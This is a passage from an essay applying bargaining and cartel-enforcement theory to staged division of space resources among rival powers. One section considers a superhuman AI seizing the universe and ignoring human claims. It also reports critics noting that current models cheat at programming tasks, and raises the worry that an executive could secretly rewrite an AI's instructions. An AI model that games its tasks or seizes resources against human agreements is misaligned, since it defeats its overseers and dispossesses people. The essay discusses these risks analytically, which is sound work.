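| 0.6 | A fights without waiting to be punished | 1 |

If A and B are equally matched, A risks only the 5 units that a fight would use up, whatever the size of the remainder, even though it nominally has 45 units to forfeit when W is 90. Its gain from a violation has to stay below 5, so with k at 0.5 the holders can release at most 10 units to it at a time. If p is 0.6 and W is 40, they can release only 2. The schedules in earlier sections are safe only if a violator cannot fight for the remainder, or would lose more by fighting than it could expect to win.

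Delay makes fighting even more attractive. If A is due nine more tranches of 5 units and δ is 0.9, they are worth about 28 units today. A fight at even odds would win A 45 units on average, and A could have their full value now if the winner can start using everything immediately. In that case, A would do better to fight unless the fight did it more than about 17 units of damage, even though A is no stronger than B.

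All this assumes that the cost of fighting stays the same as the prize grows. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) assumes instead that war destroys a fraction d of whatever the two sides are fighting over. A state is then dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than keep its present share s, if p(1 − d) is greater than s. The size of the prize doesn't affect this condition, so the danger comes from a mismatch between a state's power and its share. With p at 0.6 and s at 0.5, A is dissatisfied if war would destroy less than a sixth of the remainder.

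Powell writes about states and territory on Earth. For galaxies, the losses from fighting seem closer to fixed, at least early on, because the fighting would happen in one solar system over a prize billions of times larger. Wrecking the launch sites would leave the galaxies undamaged.

### Why a better offer may not keep the peace

Since both sides lose something by fighting, some division is always better for both than war. In the example with W at 90, if each side would lose 5 by fighting, both prefer peace as long as A's share is between about 54% and 66%. B could keep the peace by giving up a few per cent. Powell shows that in a one-off dispute where both sides know the odds, the weaker side always does better by making such an offer, because it saves what the war would have destroyed.

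If the bargaining has several stages, B has to worry about A's later demands. B may be willing to give A 60% today, but A cannot bind itself not to ask for 80% once it is stronger. Powell calls this a commitment problem and works out when it leads to war. The bargaining surplus is what would be left after giving each side as much as it could get by fighting. If power is about to shift by more than that surplus within one period, the declining side prefers to fight now. When the states are very patient, this happens if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d).

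A rise of more than 11 percentage points is enough to make war worthwhile if war destroys 10% of the prize, and the threshold is 25 points if it destroys 20%. In space, B might attack A to avoid having to consent to a tranche that would make A much stronger. Smaller tranches reduce this danger because they divide the shift in power into steps, each too small to be worth a war.

The same threshold applies to the advantage of striking first. If A would win 60% of the time by attacking first and 45% of the time after being attacked, the gap is 15 points, so neither side can safely wait when war destroys 10% of the resources.

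Powell's reading of the 1930s suggests a risk in using early tranches as a test. Britain and France made ever larger concessions to Germany without knowing how much would satisfy it. Britain went to war as it grew more confident that it was unwilling to concede enough to satisfy Germany, so learning more about Germany made war more likely. B may similarly learn from the first few tranches that A would not be satisfied with any share B was willing to give.

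Powell also describes a separate cause of war, in which a state may attack because deterring its rival year after year would use more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Holders who had to guard unreleased resources for centuries might eventually reach the same conclusion.

### Tranches that make their owners stronger

A tranche of space is a source of power because a party can use it to build more probes and weapons. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states dividing territory that affects their power in the same way. In each period, the first state announces a new division, and the second either accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on what it held in the previous period. The second state therefore has the best chance of resisting a grab if it fights immediately, before the first can use its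 gains militarily.

Fearon finds that as long as small changes in territory bring only small changes in the odds of winning a war, the second state never fights over the first small loss, even though it knows that others will follow. In each period, the first state takes exactly as much as the second will tolerate.

In the simplest case, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. The first state then gains c(1 − δ)² of the territory in every period, where c is the second state's cost of war. If a war costs as much as one period's use of all the territory and δ is 0.9, the first state gains 1% of the territory each period, and a second state that starts with half loses it all after 50 periods. If δ is 0.95, this takes 200 periods.

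The result depends on how strongly territory affects the chance of winning a war. Fearon calls it offence dominance when a small gain in territory greatly increases that chance. The larger state then eliminates the smaller one, or nearly does, even if the smaller one is making the proposals. Under defence dominance, territory matters less, and almost any starting point leads to the same stable balance. For example, if each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a percentage point to a state's chance of winning, the division settles at 52:48 when δ is 0.99 and war means losing one period's use of everything. Fearon shows that much the same patterns appear under other bargaining procedures, provided either side can choose to fight in any period.

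To apply this to a staged division, suppose A is due 70% of everything and B 30%, and that the holders have released every tranche so far in that ratio. One of Fearon's formulas makes a party's strength proportional to its holdings raised to some power a, so that A's chance of winning is

0.7ᵃ / (0.7ᵃ + 0.3ᵃ)

| Power a | A's chance of winning | Who gains by fighting | Cost needed to deter it, W = 90 |
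|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | B | 8.6 |
| 1 | 70% | nobody | 0 |
| 2 | 84% | A | 13 |
| 3 | 93% | A | 20 |

When strength is proportional to holdings, A's chance of winning, p, equals its share, s, and neither party gains by fighting. When strength is proportional to the square of holdings, A's chance of winning is about 0.84, and its losses from fighting must exceed about 13 to deter it. If strength grows less than proportionally with holdings, the smaller party is the dissatisfied one, because it is stronger than its share suggests.

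B could offer A 84% to match its power, but the larger share would make A more powerful still. With 84% of everything, A would have a 97% chance of winning, and raising its share to 97% would raise that chance to 99.9%. An equal split is the only division in which each party's chance of winning, p, equals its share, s, whatever the value of a. Even an equal split is precarious under offence dominance, since any small lead tends to grow.

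Sandberg's race for the universe, in which the group with more resources preempts the other completely, corresponds to a very high value of a. Wiblin's account of war between galaxies, where the defender usually wins, suggests a low value. The danger is therefore greatest at the beginning, when the parties share a solar system and the remainder is largest.

In Fearon's model, the first state takes everything even when p equals s and neither side ever wants a war, because its victim can only fight or give in. The holders of a remainder can respond without going to war. If A takes a slice too small to fight over, they can withhold a slightly larger slice of A's next tranche, which A won't fight over either. This works only if they can keep A out of the region they are withholding.

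### A deal between great powers

A deal can also rest on each side's fear of losing everything. In Forethought's example, two powers, meant to represent the United States and China, can share 10,000 units or gamble on winning them all, with 1 unit for the loser. Either power would give up an even chance of winning everything for any guaranteed share above 100 units, and an equal split would guarantee each of them 5,000.

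When each side is equally likely to win, the two powers have 9,800 units left to bargain over after each gets the least it would accept. That surplus falls to about 6,000 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 at 99%. Forethought concludes that they should sign early. Nobody can predict which way the odds will move, but a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards them would increase it, so waiting shrinks it on average. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, and although the stronger side may prefer to hold out, the weaker one can offer it a bigger share for signing now.

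In this example, even a power with a 92% chance of winning would accept half, whereas A refused half with a 60% chance in the seizure condition. They differ because A valued each unit equally, while Forethought's powers care far more about their first thousand units than their last. A party that wanted galaxies in order to live longer might be more like A.

Releasing the remainder in stages makes each power less afraid to break the deal, because a power that fought and lost would still have the regions it had already safely settled. The table uses Forethought's numbers, with the added assumptions that fighting itself uses up no resources and that the loser keeps its settled regions.

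| Share of the total already released | Highest chance of winning at which a power still accepts half |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 53% |

In the last row, the prize is so small that modest losses from fighting would deter most parties. The second row is more worrying, because nine-tenths of the resources are still at stake and a power can already gamble for them without risking ruin. If the winner could take the settled regions too, the limit would stay at 92%. So it may help if early settlements remain vulnerable, even though each party will want to fortify its own.

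Forethought suggests enforcing the deal through what it calls iterative growth. Both powers grow in proportion, keeping roughly the balance they agreed on, and each retaliates if the other grows too fast or tries to grab more. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and military capabilities, no single defection can be decisive, and both are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

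The SALT and START treaties met the first requirement with satellites, and START also used inspections on the ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 helped with the second by limiting defences, which kept each superpower vulnerable to the other's missiles. Similarly, Forethought suggests that each power might leave the other a way to disable its capabilities, though the attacker would lose its own capabilities too. This would raise c for both sides, so a power would need a much larger lead before breaking the deal was worthwhile.

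The hardest requirement to meet is that no single defection be decisive. Forethought acknowledges that a power might amass the key technologies in secret and then decide the outcome with one act. It suggests combining iterative growth with other methods, such as AI enforcers, and is more hopeful than not that some combination could work.

### Shutting rivals out of space

A power could also win the remainder by stopping everyone else from leaving Earth. SpaceX already launches nearly 80% of all payload sent into space and carries out 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In a podcast that Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026) published in November, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why the company's Starship rocket could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether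 the country could use that lead to lock its rivals out of space.

Weapons in orbit might stop others from launching, which launching more than anyone else does not do. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes the American plan for large numbers of space-based interceptors that can hit a missile while its engines are still burning (the boost phase). The idea dates from a 1961 Air Force programme, and the Reagan administration revived it in the Strategic Defense Initiative. Such an interceptor could presumably also hit a rocket carrying probes.

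The venture capital firm a16z argues that a country in a space war should want to deny its enemies the ability to launch, though it acknowledges that this is controversial because many rockets are commercial. A blockade would probably have many targets, since by the firm's count fourteen organisations successfully launched more than one orbital-class rocket in 2025, six of them Chinese and four American.

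Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, firing lasers from the ground or striking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to exclude others but refrain from using it. B could not rely on that restraint when signing a deal, even if Parrack may be right. If A could stop all of B's launches, A's p would be close to 1, and with W at 90 A would gain about 45 units by abandoning an equal division. To deter A, B would have to be able to inflict at least that much damage.

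B can do the most damage while A's access to space still depends on a few sites on Earth. Once A has factories in space that build from local material, strikes on its launch sites will no longer stop it. Forethought has warned that grabbing unowned resources in the solar system could let one country or company build on a temporary technological lead. The parties should therefore agree on who may launch what before anyone has industry off Earth, even if nobody expects to reach another star for decades.

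### If one party is a superhuman AI

An AI system might one day have a bigger advantage than any state. *On owning galaxies* argues that a superhuman AI would not honour human claims to the stars. It could keep the universe and use it as it liked, or hand the universe to people who might later replace the AI with another one. In the seizure condition, such an AI has a p close to 1, a small c, and perhaps no agreed share.

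According to one reply, property rights might survive, though other outcomes are also possible, and a misaligned AI would leave people with nothing. Developers might instead build AIs that follow a published set of instructions in the spirit the company intended, much as a good remote worker would. Governments and companies would then use these AIs within existing institutions, and hardly anyone in charge would have both the time and the wish to abolish property rights.

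Critics answered that current models cheat at programming tasks, which suggests they have not really absorbed their instructions. They also worried that a company's chief executive could rewrite the instructions in his own favour. The defender thought this would be very hard to do in secret, because it would take a team of loyal, highly skilled researchers. Another critic asked what would stop the company as a whole from turning its AI against everyone else.

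The two sides disagree about what the AI would want, and a release schedule cannot resolve that. Releasing resources in small tranches would not stop an AI that wanted to take everything and could easily do so, and it would be unnecessary for an AI that wanted to respect the agreement. Staged release could matter in cases between these two, such as several AI systems of similar strength, each with a real chance of losing a fight.

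### Releasing territory without releasing power

The holders can do a good deal to keep p close to s. The simplest step is to release tranches to all parties at the same time and in the agreed ratio. Suppose A and B each start with 10 units in the solar system, strength is proportional to holdings, and A receives its first 5 units one stage before B does. A then has 15 of the 25 units in use, so its p is 0.6. It could expect to win 57 of the 95 units still outstanding, although it is due only 45. If both had received their 5 units together, p would have stayed at 0.5.

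Proportional release is not enough for an unequal division when strength grows faster than holdings. In the 70:30 case, if strength grows as the square of holdings, A's chance of winning stays at 84% throughout the release. The parties would have to directly limit weapons and probe factories, or agree to a more equal split.

The holders can also choose tranches that add little military strength. A galaxy two billion light-years away is almost ideal, because it may be worth a great deal to a patient owner but nothing built there could affect a fight in the solar system for billions of years. In contrast, a party could use asteroids and orbits around the Sun to build factories and weapons within years. A designer might therefore assign distant galaxies early and release the solar system's industrial resources slowly, or keep them in common.

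Some sites would give their holder such a large advantage in a conflict that no party should receive them alone. Powell, building on Fearon's model, shows that war can break out over a mountain pass or a river if controlling it gives one side a sudden military advantage. The equivalent in space might be the orbits closest to the Sun, where one party's solar collectors could shade everyone else's.

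To settle a distant galaxy, A must still be allowed to send a probe, and a party that can launch one probe on its own can probably launch many. The holders could avoid this by running the launchers jointly and requiring both sides to approve every launch. A tranche would then be a place on a launch, and A would never have its own launcher. To seize the remainder, A would first have to capture the joint launchers or build new ones, which would make the seizure harder and give B time to respond.

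Forethought suggests more broadly that rival powers merge overlapping functions until they depend on each other, as European states did with trade policy and, for some, their currency. Parties dividing space could go further and split the work of building spacecraft, with A making the engines and B the guidance systems, so that neither could launch alone. This would create another chance of hold-up, which automatic approval after an agreed inspection would again limit.

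Joint control would have to cover every launcher, including any that a party might build in secret. The probes need so little energy that one secret launcher, used once, could take everything the holders were still keeping back.

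## Detecting violations across great distances

The holders can punish A by withholding its next tranche only if they learn of the violation before releasing that tranche and know that A was responsible. If a probe leaves from a site that nobody admits to owning, the holders can pause everyone's releases, but they can't single out the culprit.

The best time to catch a theft is at launch. Suppose A sends a probe from the solar system to one of B's galaxies, ten million light-years away. Observers near the Sun could spot the launch within hours. If they miss it, the next clear sign may be A's machines changing the galaxy itself, and light from there would reach the Sun at least 20 million years after the launch. On the earlier schedule of 13 century-long stages, the holders would have released 95% of the resources within 1,200 years, long before that light arrived.

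News may also reach the holders at different times. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies players who learn of one another's actions after random delays and can't tell when the others have heard. Cooperation can survive if the players are patient and each waits to respond until everyone has probably received the news. Each report must also be dated so that the players know which period it concerns.

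Delay weakens the threat. If news takes up to three stages to arrive, the holders can't respond to a violation until the fourth stage after it. In the simplest version of the model, this has the same effect as replacing δ with δ⁴. If δ is 0.95, δ⁴ is about 0.81, and the highest k that any endless schedule can deter falls from 19 to about 4.4.

### How much deterrence survives a long delay

Suppose a violation earns A u units a year until the holders respond L years later, when A loses a remainder then worth R. If ρ is the annual discount rate, A complies when

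u(1 − e^(−ρL))/ρ ≤ e^(−ρL) × R

The left side is today's value of L years of gains, and the right side is today's value of the loss. Let ρ be 0.00001, which would suit a party that cares equally about every future year but sees a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the agreement will collapse.

The table shows how large the remainder must be, compared with the stolen region, if both would yield a steady income forever. The third column assumes that A's gains stop when the holders respond, as in the formula. The last column assumes that A keeps the stolen region, which is more realistic for a settled galaxy.

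| Delay before the response | Today's value of 1 unit of remainder | Size needed if A's gains stop | Size needed if A keeps the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.9998 | 0.0002 times | 1.0002 times |
| 100,000 years | 0.37 | 1.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 million years | 0.000000002 | 485 million times | 485 million times |

News from a star ten light-years away can arrive, and a reply can return, within twenty years. Light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and a little over two million to arrive from Andromeda. A withheld remainder could therefore enforce the agreement among the nearest stars, might work across our galaxy, and would be nearly useless beyond it. If a refusal also had to travel back to Andromeda before it took effect, the delay would double and the remainder would have to be another 485 million times larger.

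These results depend heavily on the discount rate. If the annual risk of collapse were one in ten million, a remainder 1.2 times the size of the stolen region would be enough even after two million years. But nobody has evidence that any agreement could be that stable, and the holders would still need something left to withhold when news of a violation reached them.

### An enforcer on every probe

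Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* illustrates the problem using a trade between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in Andromeda. Earl agrees to spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy agrees to run computer copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running hedonium probably looks much like one running copies of Earl, so if Andy cheats, Earl may never find out. If Earl does find out, the news will be two million years old, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

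Historical empires faced far shorter communication delays. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that they held together when messages took up to about three months to arrive, roughly the sailing time from England to Australia in the 19th century. It is unclear how quickly control weakens with longer delays.

Even instant detection would come too late for some violations. A reckless colony might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. This would also destroy the resources held back for enforcement. The physics is uncertain, but Damon Binder estimates about a 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. A colony might also create suffering on an enormous scale, and its neighbours might be unable to intervene if defenders have the advantage in space.

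Forethought concludes that enforcement must be local and must prevent violations rather than punish them. Like the *AI 2040* space supplement, it proposes putting a superintelligent AI on every probe that leaves the solar system. This "nightwatchman" is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and their property and enforces contracts.

On arrival, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony and monitor its industry and any new AI systems it built. It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself, so each new colony would have one too. People could also ask it to enforce a private contract, such as one between Earl and Andy. Nightwatchmen at both ends could inspect their computers directly and stop either from cheating, without waiting for a signal to cross the space between them.

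One drawback Forethought admits is that the nightwatchmen's rules might be very hard to change. Overly broad rules could block moral and social progress for ever, and overly narrow ones would leave loopholes. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but if the rules were easy to update, rogue actors could alter them too.

Another drawback is that identical nightwatchmen could all share the same flaw. Using several designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one design was faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using only one leaves a 1% chance that every colony is exposed. Ten independent designs, split evenly among the colonies, would raise the chance of at least one flaw to nearly 10%, but each flaw would expose only a tenth of the colonies. Ten designs are therefore better against theft, because most colonies stay protected, while a single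 design is safer against a weapon that could destroy the universe, because one unguarded colony would be enough to use it.

Surveillance would also have to be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility in each star system, and some people would value the future less because of it. Forethought wants enforcement to target only the gravest harms and suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the universe's expansion had put the galaxies out of contact. It would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow rules.

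### While everyone is still near the Sun

Forethought's argument against later punishment concerns parties that have already spread out. Within the solar system, the speed of light causes little delay. A signal takes about 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to The Space Review, so the holders could refuse to release the next tranche almost immediately after seeing a violation.

The more serious delay is between the start of a secret project and its discovery. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario where one nation invests hugely in space manufacturing and hides the project among its existing mines and factories until it reaches a critical mass. Rivals struggling to survive on Earth have no resources to spare for a response.

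The formula for delay would badly understate this danger, because a party building a launcher in secret gains nothing until it is ready and may then capture everything at once. Suppose A and B are each due half of a remainder of 90 units, and A could take all 90 by secretly building a launcher over five years. If the holders discover the project, A loses its 45 units. Without discounting, the holders need at least a 50% chance of discovering it in time, or about 13% at each yearly inspection. If A would otherwise receive its 45 units in nine stages, with δ at 0.9, those units are worth only 28 today, and the holders need a 69% chance overall, or 21% at each inspection.

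These requirements are modest, but they apply only if inspectors have access to the places where A might build. They also depend on A accepting its punishment once caught, instead of fighting for the remainder.

The holders could use the remainder to get nightwatchmen onto the probes. They would release each new tranche to A only if all of its earlier probes had left with an approved nightwatchman. Suppose A thinks living under a nightwatchman reduces the value of any region by a fifth. On the schedule of ten equal tranches, A would gain 2 units by leaving the nightwatchman off its first probe, but it would forfeit its later tranches. Those are worth 55 units without a nightwatchman and four-fifths of that with one, so A would lose about 44. Even at the ninth stage, A would lose about 7 units to gain 2.

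At the tenth stage A would have no later tranches to lose, so the holders would have to inspect every probe before it left instead of relying on the threat. This plan also assumes that a probe without a nightwatchman takes only the region it was meant for. If it could copy itself and seize the rest of the universe, losing later tranches would not deter A at any stage.

A nightwatchman must be ready before the first probe that could win a race for space departs, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. Forethought warns that if probes went first, a rogue colony might outrun or overpower any nightwatchmen sent later. Slow probes, and probes that cannot copy themselves, may not need a nightwatchman. It would make sense for the holders to release nothing outside the solar system until a nightwatchman is ready, since waiting even a few centuries would put hardly any galaxies out of reach.

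### When an honest party looks guilty

Inspectors will sometimes accuse a party that has done nothing wrong, even if nobody stands to gain from a false accusation. An unusual burst of heat might come from a secret launcher or from an accident at a mine. If an honest party has a 2% chance of a wrongful finding at each of ten stages, it has an 18% chance of at least one:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A penalty deters A only to the extent that cheating makes it more likely. Let q be the chance that the holders find against a party that has cheated, e the chance that they find against an honest one, and P the cost of the penalty. A complies if

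(q − e) × P ≥ gain from the violation

The table compares three penalties for a theft of 5 units after the first of ten equal releases, with δ at 0.9 and e at 2%. The last column shows an honest party's average loss over the whole schedule, in present value.

| Penalty | Cost of one finding | Chance of detection needed | Average cost to an honest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose all later tranches | 52 | 12% | 4.5 |
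| Lose the next tranche | 9 | 58% | 1.1 |
| Wait one extra stage for every later tranche | 5.5 | 93% | 0.5 |

Full forfeiture works even when the holders miss most violations, but it is the harshest penalty for wrongly convicted parties and gives them as much reason to fight as guilty ones. Suspension is the gentlest penalty, but it requires near-certain detection and fails completely after the third release, when a one-stage delay loses a party less than 5 units. Taking the next tranche would be a reasonable default if inspections were fairly good.

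Waiving the penalty whenever the holders privately believe that A is honest would be a mistake, even though it might seem fairer. Green and Porter (1984) show why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their cartel see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, they fight a price war for a fixed time and then cooperate again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war hurts innocent firms, but if the firms cancelled price wars for that reason, cheating would become profitable.

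*Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) finds that firms in the same model can achieve the best symmetric results with just two levels of output, one for cooperation and one for punishment. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's later explanation that punishing more often but less severely generally wastes value, because it relies on weaker evidence, which is worse at separating good behaviour from bad.

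For example, suppose weak evidence turns up against 58% of cheats and 2% of honest parties, while strong evidence turns up against 20% of cheats and 0.1% of honest parties. To deter a theft of 5 units, the holders need a penalty of about 9 units if they act on weak evidence and 25 if they wait for strong evidence. But an honest party loses an average of 0.18 units a stage under the smaller penalty and only 0.025 under the larger one.

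The holders can apply the harsher rule only while A has 25 units left to lose. In the example of ten equal tranches, this is true up to the sixth release. After that, they would have to act on weaker evidence or find better inspectors.

A price war punishes every firm, and a pause in all releases would likewise punish every party. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, find that such shared penalties can completely fail to deter cheating. In their model, firms see one another's sales but not prices, and total sales are fixed. Suppose two firms start a price war whenever either has over 70% of the market. If one secretly cuts its price a little, it becomes more likely to pass 70%, but its rival becomes less likely to, and the two effects cancel out, so the risk of a price war stays the same.

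Cooperation becomes possible if firms that sold too much compensate those that sold too little, as happened in the citric acid cartel. That cartel also hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' sales reports. Members of the cartel for lysine, an animal-feed additive, compared their yearly sales with agreed targets. On one recording, an executive reports sales of 68,334 tons against a target of 67,000.

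The holders could similarly cut A's next tranche in proportion to how far A seems to have exceeded its share, and give B the amount cut. If measurement errors are as likely to favour A as to harm it, an honest A gains as often as it loses. When δ is 0.9, deterring cheating requires a cut of at least 1.1 times the excess if inspectors always find it, and 2.2 times if they find it half the time. This would suit small, measurable violations, such as taking too much of a shared asteroid belt, but not the secret launch of a probe that can copy itself.

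### Why faster reviews can make things worse

Shorter stages looked better earlier because A spent less time waiting for its next tranche, but they can be worse when the evidence is unreliable. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, find that partners who are already patient can sustain less cooperation when they receive information sooner or can change their actions more often. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, find that two firms selling identical goods can't collude at all if they receive a continuous stream of noisy information and can react to it quickly.

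Suppose each inspection raises an alarm 10% of the time if A is honest and 30% of the time if it is cheating. A single alarm is weak evidence, so the holders carry out ten inspections and punish A only if at least four raise alarms. They then punish A about 1% of the time if it is honest and about 35% of the time if it cheats throughout.

The holders also have to keep the count secret until the end. If A knew that the first seven inspections had raised no alarms, it could cheat during the last three without any risk of reaching four alarms. The holders would therefore do better to review the evidence once per stage, with stages long enough that each review depends on more than one or two inspections. They shouldn't wait to respond to an obvious launch, because waiting for more evidence would only give the probe a head start.

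### What could support or replace the remainder

In its March 2026 paper on early agreements, Forethought considers several ways to enforce a deal between great powers besides the iterative growth discussed earlier. One is for each side to hand some decisions to an AI system that it can't override. The system could be programmed to retaliate even when retaliation no longer helps its owner. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" was a crude version for nuclear war, but an AI could match its response to the size of the violation.

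An AI that controlled B's consent would make the threat to withhold the remainder more credible. B might be tempted to forgive A's violation to keep receiving its own tranches, but the AI would automatically refuse consent. It would also automatically punish A after a mistaken finding of a violation, so B would have to program it with graded penalties and some way to appeal.

A could also install a system that would damage A itself if it broke the agreement. If the damage was certain to exceed anything A could gain, the holders could release everything at once. But B would have to be sure that the system would work against its owner. Forethought points out that B would then have to inspect A's enforcement system as well as A's conduct. The remainder could protect B during those inspections.

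The parties might instead jointly build an enforcer, such as an impartial military force under AI control. In the past, any world police force strong enough to enforce such an agreement would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought hopes that AI systems designed by both sides could be tamper-proof and easy to check.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes how the United States and China might build a night-watchman ASI on Earth. They would first agree on a written list of its duties, then make its training open enough for each to check that the other had not inserted a secret way to control it. Only a consensus of the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. If the two countries could not trust a single system, each might have its own watch over the other's territory.

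This enforcer would also block premature claims to space. The post compares such claims to an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside Earth. According to the post, such a treaty would be illegitimate today because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations or realise how much they were giving up.

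One commenter on the post asks what would happen if countries failed to agree after the enforcer had ruled out war. On Earth, they could fall back on existing property rights, but unclaimed space has none. A fixed release schedule could serve as the fallback there if the countries agreed on the shares before giving up the option of fighting. Another commenter doubts that technology is the main obstacle, since powerful states could already bind themselves or appoint impartial human judges and rarely do.

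The remainder could help the parties while they are building the enforcer. Each would have to open its factories to inspection and perhaps surrender weapons, and the holders could release part of the remainder after each step. Once the enforcer could stop any unauthorised launch, the holders would no longer need to hold anything back. But if A captured the enforcer halfway through construction, it could probably take the remainder as well.

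Merging the parties' functions would make violations easier to see. If A and B ran their launch sites together, B's staff or AI systems would be present at every launch, so B would not have to infer from a distance what A was doing. Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) for rival powers to develop frontier AI jointly, which might also stop either side from secretly gaining the technology to break the deal. The remainder would be unnecessary if neither party could reach space without the other, but its holders would have reason to keep some of it for as long as either party might have a separate programme.

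Forethought worries that decision-makers may find AI enforcement too strange or untested to accept. A reader of its essay on nightwatchmen suggests starting inside the solar system, increasing people's resources tenfold at a time and checking what goes wrong before the next increase. About nine increases would bring people to their share of a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors around the Sun. The reader wants to find failures while distances are still short. The plan would be good at finding accidents and software faults but worse at exposing bad faith, because such steep increases would give an opportunist a reason to wait before cheating.

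## What experiments and phased agreements between states show

In theory, an opportunist will behave well in a small early stage if a much larger one comes next. Economists have tested this prediction in the laboratory, usually with students playing for a few dollars. Governments have staged agreements with far more at stake, but we can't observe how the same agreement would have gone on a different schedule.

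### Two stages with the same partner

For *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) recruited 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin. In each of 20 rounds, students played a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner, then changed partners for the next round. This produced 1,100 pairings. In each game, a player could either keep a sum or give the partner three times as much. The sums in the two games always added up to 10 points, but a computer varied the split at random. A point was worth two or six cents, and the students received between $7 and $24.

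The table shows some of the results. Together, a pair would earn 20 points if neither ever cooperated and 60 if both always did.

| Share of the stakes in stage two | Cooperated in stage one | Cooperated in stage two | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

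Starting small helped, up to a point. Andreoni and Samuelson estimate that earnings peak when the second stage is one and a half to two times as large as the first. Even then, pairs captured only about a third of the possible gain from cooperating.

Many players waited for the bigger prize before betraying their partners. Among pairings with money at stake in both stages, there were 232 in which both players cooperated in the first stage, but both cooperated again in only 26 of those. Cooperation followed by betrayal was common when the second stage was the larger one and rare when the first was.

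The counts also allow a rough estimate of how much a player lost by cheating. Players who had cooperated in stage one cooperated again 28% of the time if their partner had also cooperated, and 15% of the time if their partner had defected. At those average rates, betraying a cooperative partner in stage one cost a player about 0.4 times the second-stage sum. A purely selfish player would therefore have cooperated in stage one only if the second stage was at least about two and a half times as large as the first.

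The experiment mainly tests trust and gives only a weak incentive to cooperate. A player who cheated risked losing the partner's goodwill but kept full access to the second stage. Everyone also knew that the second stage was the last. Cooperation in that stage averaged 20% over the whole experiment and 11% in the last ten rounds, so the students seem to have learned some backward induction with experience, or at least to expect less of their partners.

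In a later experiment, reported in *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016), players chose the split themselves. They came to choose a small first stage, and gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed the same split. This is mildly encouraging for parties that must negotiate their own schedule.

### Raising the stakes for a group

A and B also have a coordination problem, since consenting to a release may make sense for each only if the other consents too. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020) study this problem in isolation in *One Step at a Time*. They put 256 people, mostly students, into 64 groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each period, every member received 20 points and chose whether to contribute a fixed stake. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake; otherwise, those who had contributed lost it.

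Eighteen groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, for all twelve periods. Another 18 had a stake of 2 points for six periods and then jumped to the high stake. For a third set of 18, the stake rose by 2 points a period until it reached the high stake. In the seventh period, when all the groups faced the high stake, 12 of the gradual groups succeeded, compared with 6 of those that had jumped and 3 of those that had started high. In the last period, 11 of the gradual groups succeeded, and the numbers for the other two sets were the same as in the seventh.

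The remaining ten groups started high with a larger show-up fee, to test whether the gradual groups did better merely because they had earned more by then. The extra earnings did not explain the difference. But the evidence that a gradual rise works better than a sudden jump is fairly weak (p = 0.06 over the last six periods), and the advantage of the jump over starting high could easily be due to chance.

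Groups that failed once rarely recovered. Players learned only that somebody had not contributed, not how many, so one nervous member could permanently discourage the other three. When Ye and colleagues reshuffled the groups, people from the gradual treatment were more likely to contribute at first (86% against 74%), but the difference disappeared by the next period and they earned no more than anyone else.

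No player in this experiment could profit from betrayal. A player who held out while the other three contributed earned less, so k, as defined here, was negative. The experimenters also withheld nothing, because the stakes rose on schedule even for groups that had failed. The result is relevant to tasks that every party wants to succeed, such as starting joint inspections, but not to whether a party would steal a galaxy.

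Ye and colleagues discuss contrary evidence from an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen on subsidies meant to revive contributions after cooperation had failed. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it at once worked better than raising it gradually. Holders trying to restart a broken agreement might therefore do better with one conspicuous step than with another series of small ones.

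### Giving little by little

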